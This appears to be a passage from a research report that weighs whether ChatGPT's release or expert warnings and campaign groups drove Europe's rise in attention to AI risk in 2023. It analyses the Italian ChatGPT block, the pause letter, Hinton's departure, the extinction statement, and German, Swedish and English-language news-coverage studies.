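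The block also gave economists an unplanned test of how much Italians were using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) noted in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that nobody had reliable data on its spread and that media hype could have given a misleading picture. They compared searches in Italy and other EU countries. On 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which let users appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's scale. The difference averaged about 21 points over the week. Use of a hard-to-detect route into Tor, a network that hides where its users are, also rose by about 9%.

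Kreitmeir and Raschky also followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as expected to release finished software. They take this as a first sign that people were already using ChatGPT for skilled work. The result is fragile because releases are rare, the other measures of output did not clearly change, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect. The VPN searches are better evidence that a good number of Italians wanted ChatGPT enough to look for a way around the block.

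### The task force and the Council paper

Italy's action prompted regulators in other countries to consider ChatGPT too. On 13 April the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, decided to set up a task force on ChatGPT. Its stated purpose was to "foster cooperation and to exchange information" on possible enforcement, according to Advanced Television's *EDPB ChatGPT taskforce* (2023). Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023) reports that Spain's authority announced a preliminary investigation the same day, and that Germany's data protection commissioner had said Germany could follow Italy.

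The minutes of that meeting, the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), suggest that alarm about ChatGPT was limited. The main item is a dispute over Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. ChatGPT appears at the end, under any other business, as an update from the Italian members. Members probably set up the task force mainly to avoid inconsistent national decisions.

The Council's research team finished their paper on 24 April. Its disclaimer says it is not an official position of the Council, so it shows what some well-placed staff were thinking about, not what governments had decided. The paper considers whether public administrations should use language models. The team saw considerable benefits, since the models could answer routine questions at any hour, summarise long documents and help citizens write to officials. They then assessed the risks against eight principles of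 public administration. They worried that nobody can explain how a model reached a decision on someone's benefits, that training data from the English-language internet carry the values of one part of American society, and that lobbyists could flood officials with tailor-made letters. Civil servants who relied on the tools might also lose skills. The team expected that more accurate models could in one way be riskier, because people would check them less.

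Officials in both Rome and Brussels dealt with present harms, using ideas and laws that were older than ChatGPT. Stanzione could act within ten days of the data leak only because the GDPR already gave him the power. This supports the view that Europe was already attentive, but it concerns Europe's ability to respond. The Garante had the same powers in October 2022, when ChatGPT had not yet been released. Norbert Jastroch came close to combining the two accounts in *The Chatbot Hype* (2023), a post on the Commission's AI discussion platform. He thought the excitement over chatbots was making the public more aware of regulation, while the European debate rested on work the Commission had begun more than five years earlier.

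### A death in Belgium

On 28 March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre Belgique* reported that a Belgian man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow told the newspaper that without the chatbot he would still be alive. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the case a serious precedent.

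Eliza was a character on Chai, an app from an American company other than OpenAI. It ran on a model adapted from GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. The case is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT caused harm, and companies could have built similar chatbots without OpenAI's launch.

The Belgian case could still support a looser version of this view. By March 2023 many newspaper readers had tried a chatbot or knew someone who had, so they could understand how a person might confide in one, and journalists could treat the death as part of a larger story about AI. But a widow who blames a machine for her husband's death would probably have made the news in any year. The case may have been a separate cause of concern that owed little to ChatGPT or the experts. Attention to AI risk in the spring of 2023 could have grown partly because several unrelated things went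 wrong in the same few weeks.

### What changed before the warnings

The order of events allows a rough test of whether ChatGPT or expert warnings started the rise. Attention should have risen from December 2022 if ChatGPT started it, but should have stayed fairly flat until late March 2023 if the warnings did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | DALL-E 2 and Midjourney enter beta testing |
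| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Searches and news coverage jump; writers object on Twitter |
| January 2023 | Microsoft extends its investment in OpenAI; tweets about ChatGPT rise again |
| February 2023 | Breton comments on ChatGPT; the Garante acts against Replika; Google, Microsoft and Meta announce rival products |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
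| 20 March 2023 | A fault in ChatGPT exposes users' data |
| Late March 2023 | The open letter calling for a pause appears; *La Libre Belgique* reports the suicide |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data |
| 13 April 2023 | The EDPB sets up its task force |
| 24 April 2023 | The Council's research team finish their paper |
| 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT returns to Italy |
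| 30 May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act |

The warnings cannot have started the rise, because searches, mass use, the growth in news coverage, the first wave of criticism and school bans all came before the open letter. In January, Sciences Po, a university in Paris, forbade students to use ChatGPT without acknowledging it, and by the end of March some schools and universities around the world had blocked the website over plagiarism (Associated Press, 2023).

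The causes of the official actions against ChatGPT are harder to identify. Most newspapers reported the open letter on 29 March, one day before the Italian order, and Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, remarked on the coincidence. But none of Stanzione's grounds resembles the letter's concern about increasingly powerful AI, and the Garante cited the data leak as its reason. Public alarm may have made such a drastic order easier to defend, but the Garante would probably have issued it anyway.

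From April 2023 onwards, timing can no longer show whether ChatGPT or the warnings about AI caused the rise in attention. GPT-4, the leak, the letter, the Belgian report and the Italian block all came within 17 days, and the block made news around the world. The later half of the news articles that Ryazanov and colleagues studied runs to 31 May, so it includes about two months of news about the warnings. Either cause could therefore explain the greater emphasis on danger in those articles, and the researchers state that they do not establish causality. A German poll from the Allensbach institute, which Jastroch cites, found that 40% of people were mainly worried about AI and 20% mainly welcomed it, but newspapers published it in late April 2023, too late to show what Germans thought before the warnings.

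The two causes are also not fully independent. The letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and without OpenAI's products it probably would not have taken the same form or drawn the same interest from journalists. If indirect causes count, ChatGPT deserves credit for much of what the experts achieved.

The debate could also have grown in ways other than spreading from users to officials. Bruinsma and colleagues found tentative support for the idea that academics, rather than politicians, were steering the debate in Swedish opinion pages. Academics write a large share of such pieces on any technical subject, so this is weak evidence about who set the agenda elsewhere. But it does suggest that people who had read about AI for years did much of the interpreting in Sweden, even if ChatGPT had attracted the audience.

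The account is weakest on extinction risk. The writers on Twitter were worried about their work, the universities about cheating, and the Garante about privacy and children. People could develop these worries by using ChatGPT or reading about its faults, but a chatbot that invents facts and writes passable essays gives its users little reason, by itself, to think about human extinction.

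## The view that expert warnings and campaigns caused the rise

Those who hold this view accept that ChatGPT got people interested in AI, but argue that scientists and organised groups then turned this interest into concern about risk. ChatGPT's users could not find out for themselves whether a much more capable successor might escape human control, so on that question they had to rely on people who study AI.

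On this view, ChatGPT drew attention to AI and the experts changed how people framed it. The view can therefore accept that attention began to rise before the warnings of spring 2023. It uses the warnings only to explain why so much of the later talk was about danger, and about extinction in particular. A stronger version holds that the warnings also increased the total amount of attention, but this is much harder to check because so much else happened that spring.

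### The pause letter

The first of the three best-known warnings was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival. The letter is dated 22 March, but the press began covering it a week later. Kahn's (2023) *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* reported the first signatories in the American magazine *Fortune* on the morning of 29 March. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures.

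The signatories wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable, and to cover all the key companies. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose it. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, but no major laboratory paused.

The letter does not contain the word "extinction", although people often remember it as a warning about that. Its central passage consists of four questions, about machines that flood the media with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control over civilisation. The first two are close to worries that many readers already had, and several of the policies it recommends, such as watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm, address similar worries. Somebody who cared only about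 disinformation and jobs could have agreed with at least half of the letter.

The first footnote also mixes the two kinds of risk, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* next to a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, responded with a statement calling for a focus on concrete, short-term risks instead. The footnote also cites *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, in which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that AI well short of human level could make other known threats to humanity worse. Bucknall did the work as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam.

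The campaign was not especially aimed at Europe. The institute offered the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in German, Italian or Polish, so most Europeans will have learned of it from newspapers. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, announced it to just over 25,000 subscribers worldwide. Sweden was a partial exception, because the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the letter, is Swedish and Swedish media sometimes consult him as an expert.

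### Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born scientist whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He denied that he had left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

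Hinton told *The New York Times* that people would soon be unable to tell what was true, that AI might take jobs, and that it might become smarter than people. He had once thought the last of these was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. His change of mind was probably bigger news than the warning itself, since Bostrom and others had been warning about smarter-than-human AI for years with little front-page coverage.

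Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) opens by saying that sounding alarms about AI had become "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era". It names Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former American statesman Henry Kissinger, and adds that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention. This fits the idea that ChatGPT created an audience for warnings to which scientists lent authority, though it is one reporter's impression. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, compiled its article from news agency copy about an interview in an American newspaper, which suggests how such warnings reached Europe.

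Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence format so that people who disagreed about remedies could sign. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. European signatories included Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

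Within days, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. On 13 September, von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, read the whole sentence aloud to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar* lists her lectern there among the "surprising" places that the question of extinction had reached, along with the White House and 10 Downing Street.

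Von der Leyen's speech is the clearest evidence that an expert warning changed what a European leader talked about. ChatGPT alone might have led a Commission president to mention chatbots, jobs or disinformation, but it is hard to see why she would have mentioned extinction without the scientists. Her proposals were much more ordinary. She urged Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act quickly, offered AI start-ups access to European supercomputers, and suggested an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one for climate science. Of these, only the panel was a plausible response to the extinction warning she had just read out.

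### The campaign groups

The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying in Brussels long before the letter. Its office there opened in mid-2021 and had a staff of three, according to a late-2022 Politico report relayed by the Armenian news site NEWS.am. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, directed its European policy. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right MEP, found the team pragmatic and well informed, if "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". When Brakel explained the institute's concerns, he started with an autopilot that pilots could not overrule and algorithms that had helped to provoke the storming of the US Capitol. The institute existed to prevent human extinction, but it evidently thought present harms were the better way to open a conversation in Brussels.

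The Future of Life Institute's money came largely from people who had grown rich through technology. NEWS.am names Musk, Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The institute calls Buterin its largest donor by far, but says he has no role in its decisions. It also says it refuses money from Big Tech and from companies that want to build AGI. In 2025 it raised little and relied mostly on its reserves, which few campaign groups can do. According to the institute's profile of Risto Uuk, its head of European policy, he contributed to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI and leads a newsletter about the Act with more than 50,000 subscribers.

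The Existential Risk Observatory has much less money. Its director, Otto Barten, appealed for donations between the AI summits in Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025), when it had enough money for about five months. It had received modest grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and ICFG, a Brussels think tank. In two years it had published four pieces in the American magazine *Time* and placed about 20 other items in the media. It had also held four debates that brought scientists such as Bengio together with journalists and members of parliament, some timed to precede the AI summits. Barten estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two leading articles and ten supporting ones.

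Barten also gives a "conversion rate" of 34% to 50%, the share of readers who newly connected AI with human extinction after reading one of the Observatory's articles. About half of the effect lasted. Each of these tests had only 50 participants, so a true rate of 42% could easily produce a result anywhere between 28% and 56%. An earlier set of the Observatory's tests, on 500 American and Dutch residents, had no comparison group. People asked to list possible causes of extinction right after reading an article on AI and extinction may write what they think the researcher wants. The tests make it plausible that such articles can change minds, but they don't measure how many Europeans read them.

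Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. About five people came to its first protest that month, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In May 2024 its supporters protested in 13 countries, and in 2026 about 300 people marched with it in London. By then it had spent less than $600,000 in three years. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists donations, grants and merchandise as the group's sources of income. It also names Barten as secretary of the unpaid board, so the two Dutch groups are not really independent of each other. In an undated tally, PauseAI claims more than 1,000 members and more than 30 appearances in major news outlets, podcasts and documentaries.

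None of these groups could have started the rise on its own. Meindertsma founded PauseAI half a year into the rise, so it was more a result than a cause. The Future of Life Institute had an office, donors and a message in Brussels for about 18 months before ChatGPT's release, but influenced only a few legislators and hardly anybody else. Four months after the release, one letter from the same institute drew worldwide attention. This comparison is crude, since GPT-4 and the list of famous signatories also helped, but it suggests that the warnings depended on the public attention ChatGPT had already drawn to AI.

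Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) share the campaigners' aim of getting the public to demand stricter rules, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they conclude that talk of extinction has not produced that demand. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the letter, the statement and the first AI summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers also asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of various messages about AI. Messages about extinction did worst, while those about jobs and children did best.

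Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone alarmed by Hinton would probably have searched for "Hinton", not "AI extinction". The message test included no Europeans, and Trippenbach and colleagues were arguing for a different kind of campaign, so they had some stake in the result. But PauseAI's own experience supports the same conclusion. Its organisers recall that at their conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them and asked for more public support. She would probably not have needed to ask if three years of warnings had turned most Europeans' interest in AI into fear of extinction.

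### Who wrote about risk in Sweden

The study of Swedish opinion pages by Bruinsma and colleagues is the best available check on whether experts led the discussion in a European country. Among the 74 articles about AI that remained from the original 318, the most common topic was ethics, with 16, followed by regulation with 10. The breakdown by type of author is the most useful part:

| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
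|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

The published totals for some of these groups differ from the sum of their rows by one or two articles, too few to change the pattern. For example, Bruinsma and colleagues credit politicians with 14 articles, although the three categories add up to 12.

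Academics wrote more articles than any other group, and 22 of their 31 were mainly about a risk. Only a quarter of the politicians' articles were, and no politician wrote about long-term risk. This is what one would expect if experts turned interest into concern. But the breakdown treats more than 20 years as a single period, so it cannot show whether academics became more important after ChatGPT's release.

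Swedish computer scientists also never wrote about long-term risk on the opinion pages, at least not by October 2023. They contributed to 15 articles, of which 13 were about short-term risk. The long-term warnings came mainly from philosophers, economists and the one persistent mathematician. This is rather surprising, because much of the authority of the 2023 warnings came from Hinton and Bengio being computer scientists.

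The two sides had already argued in Gothenburg's main newspaper, *Göteborgs-Posten*, before the pause letter appeared. On 18 February 2023, it published an article that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and described ChatGPT as only a small step from AGI. Six days later, it published another, headlined "Skrämsel om AI döljer de verkliga problemen" ("Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems"). Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second article, also co-wrote the study, so her colleagues coded that article in her place. Swedish academics therefore did not need an American campaign to start arguing about extinction, and ChatGPT seems to have been enough to prompt the first article.

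The number of articles began to grow quickly in January 2023, with articles on short-term risk increasing more than those on long-term risk. If the warnings had mainly directed attention to extinction, articles on long-term risk should have increased more. A looser version of this view could explain the pattern, since the pause letter and Hinton's warnings also covered jobs and disinformation, and critics responded with articles about present harms. However, that version would be compatible with almost any result.

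The sample is very small, with only 11 articles in the long-term category, so two or three more or fewer would change the result. The three coders divided the articles among themselves, and Bruinsma and colleagues report no test of how often they would have agreed on which risks were concrete and which were hypothetical. The study also covers only signed opinion pieces, whose writers tend to be arguing for a position.

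### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If the warnings did put extinction on the agenda, they may have pushed AI's existing harms off it. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* argued in an editorial that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. Human Rights Watch made a similar complaint. Some critics added that AI companies stood to gain from the warnings, because warning about a product's terrifying power also advertises it, and because a distant catastrophe is a more comfortable subject than biased software already on the market.

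If the complaint is right that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, the campaigns raised concern about extinction at the expense of attention to discrimination, surveillance and fraud. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. The argument assumes that talk of extinction has effects such as more hype, more investment and more prominence for technology executives, and that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Each step can fail. Hype and investment did increase, for instance, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the increase and that worries about extinction followed. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract people somewhat if it is very abstract and explicitly plays down current harms.

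Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

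In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated various dangers and benefits, judging, depending on the experiment, whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how great their impact would be if they happened.

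The extinction headlines did what a campaigner would hope. They raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The critics' question is what the same headlines did to people's views of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | First result | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
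| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Most of these numbers are increases, so people who had read about extinction were, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms. Only the February result remains statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses in the study. In every group in the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

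Only the fall of 0.42 favours the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur when the experiment was repeated, so it may well be due to chance. But the repeat was entirely American, and the original is the only experiment that included any Europeans. The evidence for Europe is therefore mixed and comes from 1,500 people in Britain. The participants were also volunteers from a paid survey website, balanced by gender and political ideology but not otherwise representative of either country.

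By 2024 most participants had probably heard that some scientists feared extinction. If the previous year's warnings had already drawn their attention away from present harms, the control group would have been affected too, and comparing the groups would not show the effect. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could give both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how these dangers compete for a newspaper's front page or a parliamentary committee's limited number of hearings.

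Political distraction could therefore happen even if no member of the public were distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the experiments as evidence against the simple claim that individuals lose interest in present harms, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release from her university on AlphaGalileo, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

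The European evidence on institutions is thin and so far gives the critics little support. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and then called for a law that mostly concerns present harms to be adopted quickly. In Sweden, the number of articles on short-term risk grew faster than the number on extinction in the months when the warnings were most prominent. Neither case shows what would have happened without the warnings, and officials may have spent time on distant dangers that they would otherwise have spent on benefit algorithms or facial recognition. Finding out would require comparing budgets, staff and committee hours before and after 2023.

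### What to expect if each account is right

The three accounts can all be partly right, since one might explain the news coverage and another the legislation. Their predictions differ most clearly on when attention would rise and what people would then discuss.

| Area | If Europe was already attentive | If ChatGPT caused the rise | If warnings and campaigns caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Coverage grows steadily before November 2022 and deals with the same dangers afterwards | Coverage jumps from December 2022, mostly about chatbots, their uses and their faults | The share of coverage about danger, and especially extinction, rises from late March 2023 |
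| Public opinion | Many people are already worried before ChatGPT, and the level changes little | Worry grows as people use or hear about chatbots, and centres on jobs, cheating and privacy | More people name AI unprompted as a threat to humanity after spring 2023 |
| Political speech | Politicians speak about AI more often but keep the categories of 2018 to 2021 | Mentions rise from early 2023 and often refer to ChatGPT | Politicians quote the scientists and begin to talk about extinction or loss of control |
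| Law | The AI Act passes largely as the Commission proposed it in 2021, with changes that were under way before ChatGPT | Legislators add or greatly expand rules for chatbots and the models behind them | Legislators add rules for the most capable models that are meant to prevent catastrophes |

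## Whether news coverage turned towards risk or only grew

News outlets can print more warnings about AI by publishing more about AI in general, or by devoting a larger share of their AI coverage to its dangers. People who only glance at the news will come across more warnings in both cases, but those who read every story about AI will notice a difference only if the share has risen.

Whether coverage turned towards risk or only grew also matters for the dispute over causes. A popular chatbot could explain an increase in stories of every kind, whereas expert warnings should have increased the share of stories about danger, especially extinction.

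### The size of the increase

Germany has a monthly count that begins well before the launch. For CAIS's *MeMo:KI*, a project that monitors coverage of AI, researchers collect articles from the 34 German print and online outlets with the largest market shares. They include an article only if its title, subheading or first paragraph names AI, which keeps out most passing mentions. The counts appear in the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), a chart from Germany's federal agency for civic education:

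| Period | AI articles per month |
|---|---|
| 2020 (average) | 108 |
| 2021 (average) | 122 |
| 2022 (average) | 113 |
| January 2023 | 365 |
| February 2023 | 552 |
| March 2023 | 500 |
| April 2023 | 576 |
| May 2023 | 674 |

The German count gives little support to the idea that news attention was already building, because coverage stayed flat for three years even as the Commission published its White Paper and proposed the AI Act. Coverage then rose, and 78% of the increase from the 2022 average to the May 2023 figure had occurred by February, before the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. Those warnings may have contributed to coverage in May, when there were 22% more articles than in February.

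Individual newspapers differed a great deal. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, collected headlines about AI from ten newspapers in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Eight are European (one national and one regional newspaper each from the UK, Spain, France and Germany) and two are American. The number of headlines rose about fivefold, from 273 to 1,409.

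The number of AI headlines only roughly doubled in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and *La Voz de Galicia*, a regional paper in north-western Spain, because both had already covered AI a lot. *La Voz de Galicia* had published 79 in the six months before the launch, more than *The Guardian*'s 54. After the launch, the number rose almost fivefold in *The Guardian*, 27-fold in the *Manchester Evening News* and nearly 38-fold in the *Münchner Merkur*, though the last two had published very few before.

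Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites. The monthly average rose more than sixfold, from 132 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 842 in the six months after. They write in the abstract that media attention "rose tenfold", but the sixfold figure in the body of the paper matches these averages.

AI also seems to have become the main subject of more articles, as the average number of mentions per article rose from 8.8 to 11.8. At most of the 18 sites, between half and three quarters of the articles after the launch mentioned ChatGPT, so many were about AI but not about ChatGPT.

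The researchers give their results on danger for all 18 sites together, of which eight are American, five Indian and five British. The results therefore describe popular English-language news as a whole, and apply to Britain only as far as British outlets resemble the others. They may not be very similar. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research in which American articles on generative AI were more positive than those from other English-speaking countries, mostly because of specialised and local outlets.

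A sixfold rise can also start from a low base. AI articles were a growing but small share of the news, for example 0.9% of *The New York Times*'s output, according to a summary of *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which compares several world regions.

### How much more of it was about danger

Ryazanov and colleagues used frame semantics to study how the articles described AI. In this linguistic approach, a word calls up a typical situation with roles for the people and things in it. The word "warning", for example, calls up a situation with a speaker and a topic. If artists warn against AI-generated images, the artists are the speakers and the images are part of the topic.

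Linguists call each of these situations a frame. It is much smaller than the framing of an article, since one sentence can contain several frames. Software found 420,155 frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The researchers then chose 19 types related to danger, including warnings, risks, attacks, weapons, thefts and catastrophes, and counted how often they occurred.

The share of articles with at least one danger frame, combined with the monthly averages, gives the number of danger-related articles:

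| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Share with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related articles per month | about 50 | about 377 |

If the share of danger-related articles had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 of them per month after the launch. Growth in coverage alone accounts for 267 of the 327 extra articles per month, or about four fifths. The higher share accounts for the other 60, but it would have added only nine if total coverage had stayed at 132 articles per month.

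Even the rise in the share of articles with a danger frame is partly an artefact. The software analysed only sentences that mentioned AI, and later articles gave it more to analyse, averaging nearly a fifth more frames each. An article with more frames is more likely to contain at least one about danger, even if the writer is no more worried. The proportion of all frames that concerned danger is a fairer measure. It rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, an increase of about a quarter and far too large to be explained by chance, but danger still accounted for only about one frame in 46.

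### AI as helper and AI as threat

Many sentences with danger words do not present AI as the threat, for instance when a bank uses AI against fraud. Two annotators each read 200 danger-related sentences from before ChatGPT's launch and judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of them. For another 200 from after the launch, their figures were 64% and 67.5%, so the share roughly doubled.

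This change is much larger than the change in the share of articles. With samples of 200, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, which is too small to explain a difference of around 30 points. Both annotators found the change, and they agreed with each other more than 75% of the time.

The danger frames in the researchers' tables total 861 before ChatGPT's launch and 8,146 after it. If the annotators' percentages hold for all of them, AI was the threat in roughly 270 to 300 before the launch and 5,200 to 5,500 after. The total number of frames of all kinds grew about 7.6-fold, so had the proportions stayed the same, AI would have been the threat in only 2,000 to 2,300 frames after the launch. On these figures, growth in coverage explains 34% to 40% of the increase in frames where AI was the threat, and a change in what journalists wrote explains the rest. This estimate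 is rough because it applies percentages from a small sample of sentences to a much larger number of frames.

News coverage of AI therefore both grew and turned towards risk. The growth explains most of the increase in articles with some danger-related language, but passages that presented AI as the danger multiplied mainly because journalists had started to write about AI differently.

The counts for individual frames fit this. Warnings tripled as a share of all frames, and frames about a risky situation, signalled by words like "risk", "harm" and "safe", nearly doubled. Among the danger frames, only the one for being in a difficult situation clearly fell as a share, and 82% of its cases came from the word "problem". Ryazanov and colleagues could not explain the fall. Writers before the launch may have more often mentioned problems that AI might solve, but the difficult-situation frame was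 never common enough to account for much of the change the annotators found.

The figures show that coverage became more critical, but the paper's conclusion that it became "much more alarmist" seems too strong. A sober report on a court case about AI-assisted fraud would count the same as a prophecy of doom, because both present AI as a source of danger. The word "safe" is also a problem, since the total may include a company's assurance that its chatbot is safe.

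### Fraud, cheating and threats without a name

Sentences that presented AI as the danger increased for two main reasons. The larger was concern about particular uses of AI, especially fraud and abuse. Journalists worried about deepfakes throughout the period, and after ChatGPT and similar tools appeared, they also worried about cheating in exams and convincing fraudulent emails. Some later articles also reported harm to the mental health of people who talked to chatbots.

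The other reason was an increase in sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI. Their share of the danger-related sentences roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% according to one annotator and from 16% to 30.5% according to the other. Phrases like "the dangers of AI" became common enough for journalists to use them without saying what the dangers were, so readers could take them to mean job losses, disinformation or the end of humanity.

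Extinction risk does not seem to have made up a large share of news coverage. About 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI) both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Frames about catastrophe, destruction and killing did not change significantly as a share of the total either. The number of articles mentioning AGI still rose, from 15 in the six months before the launch to 100 in the six months after, because coverage grew overall.

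The flat figure for AGI is an imperfect measure of attention to extinction, because journalists can write about extinction without mentioning AGI, and some of the vague threats may have been about it. More importantly, the sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it misses most of the reporting on the best-known extinction warning of the year. The figure is therefore evidence about the effects of the pause letter and Hinton's interviews, but hardly any evidence about the effects of the statement.

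German journalists had similar concerns. Meißner (2024), in *Risks and opportunities of 'generative A.I.'*, examined 560 articles that large German online news outlets published on ChatGPT and other text generators between November 2022 and April 2023. The most prominent risk was fake content, a present harm that anybody could produce with these tools in a few minutes. In the Swedish opinion pages, too, articles on short-term risk increased more than those on long-term risk.

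For the EU as a whole, *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studied how talk of risk shifted in policy-related documents and media articles around two events, the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT's release and the introduction of the AI Act. The study combined automated text analysis with close reading. The themes that stood out were cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and what happens when risks occur at scale.

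Two of these themes hardly appear in the English-language results. The concern about computing power is as much about Europe's economic position as about AI's dangers, and it resembles some MEPs' fear in 2017 of having to follow standards set elsewhere. Literacy is more a remedy than a risk. The last theme could cover catastrophes, but it could equally cover a fault in one model that thousands of companies have built into their products. The list does not show how much of the coverage was about risk, but it suggests that the European debate about general-purpose AI had its own practical concerns and was not just a repeat of the American argument about extinction.

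### A mostly favourable press

German coverage became more critical but remained favourable on the whole. Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) found in *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* that German news before the launch tended to put the economic benefits of AI first. In Meißner's sample from the months around and after the launch, articles still mentioned opportunities more often than risks. CAIS reports the same from its monitoring since 2021, with most coverage about the economy, especially efficiency gains.

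German readers therefore encountered far more articles about AI in 2023, with more good news and more bad news, and the good still outweighed the bad. This falls short of the "moral technology panic" that other writers had predicted ChatGPT would set off. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* examines that possibility for the Netherlands.

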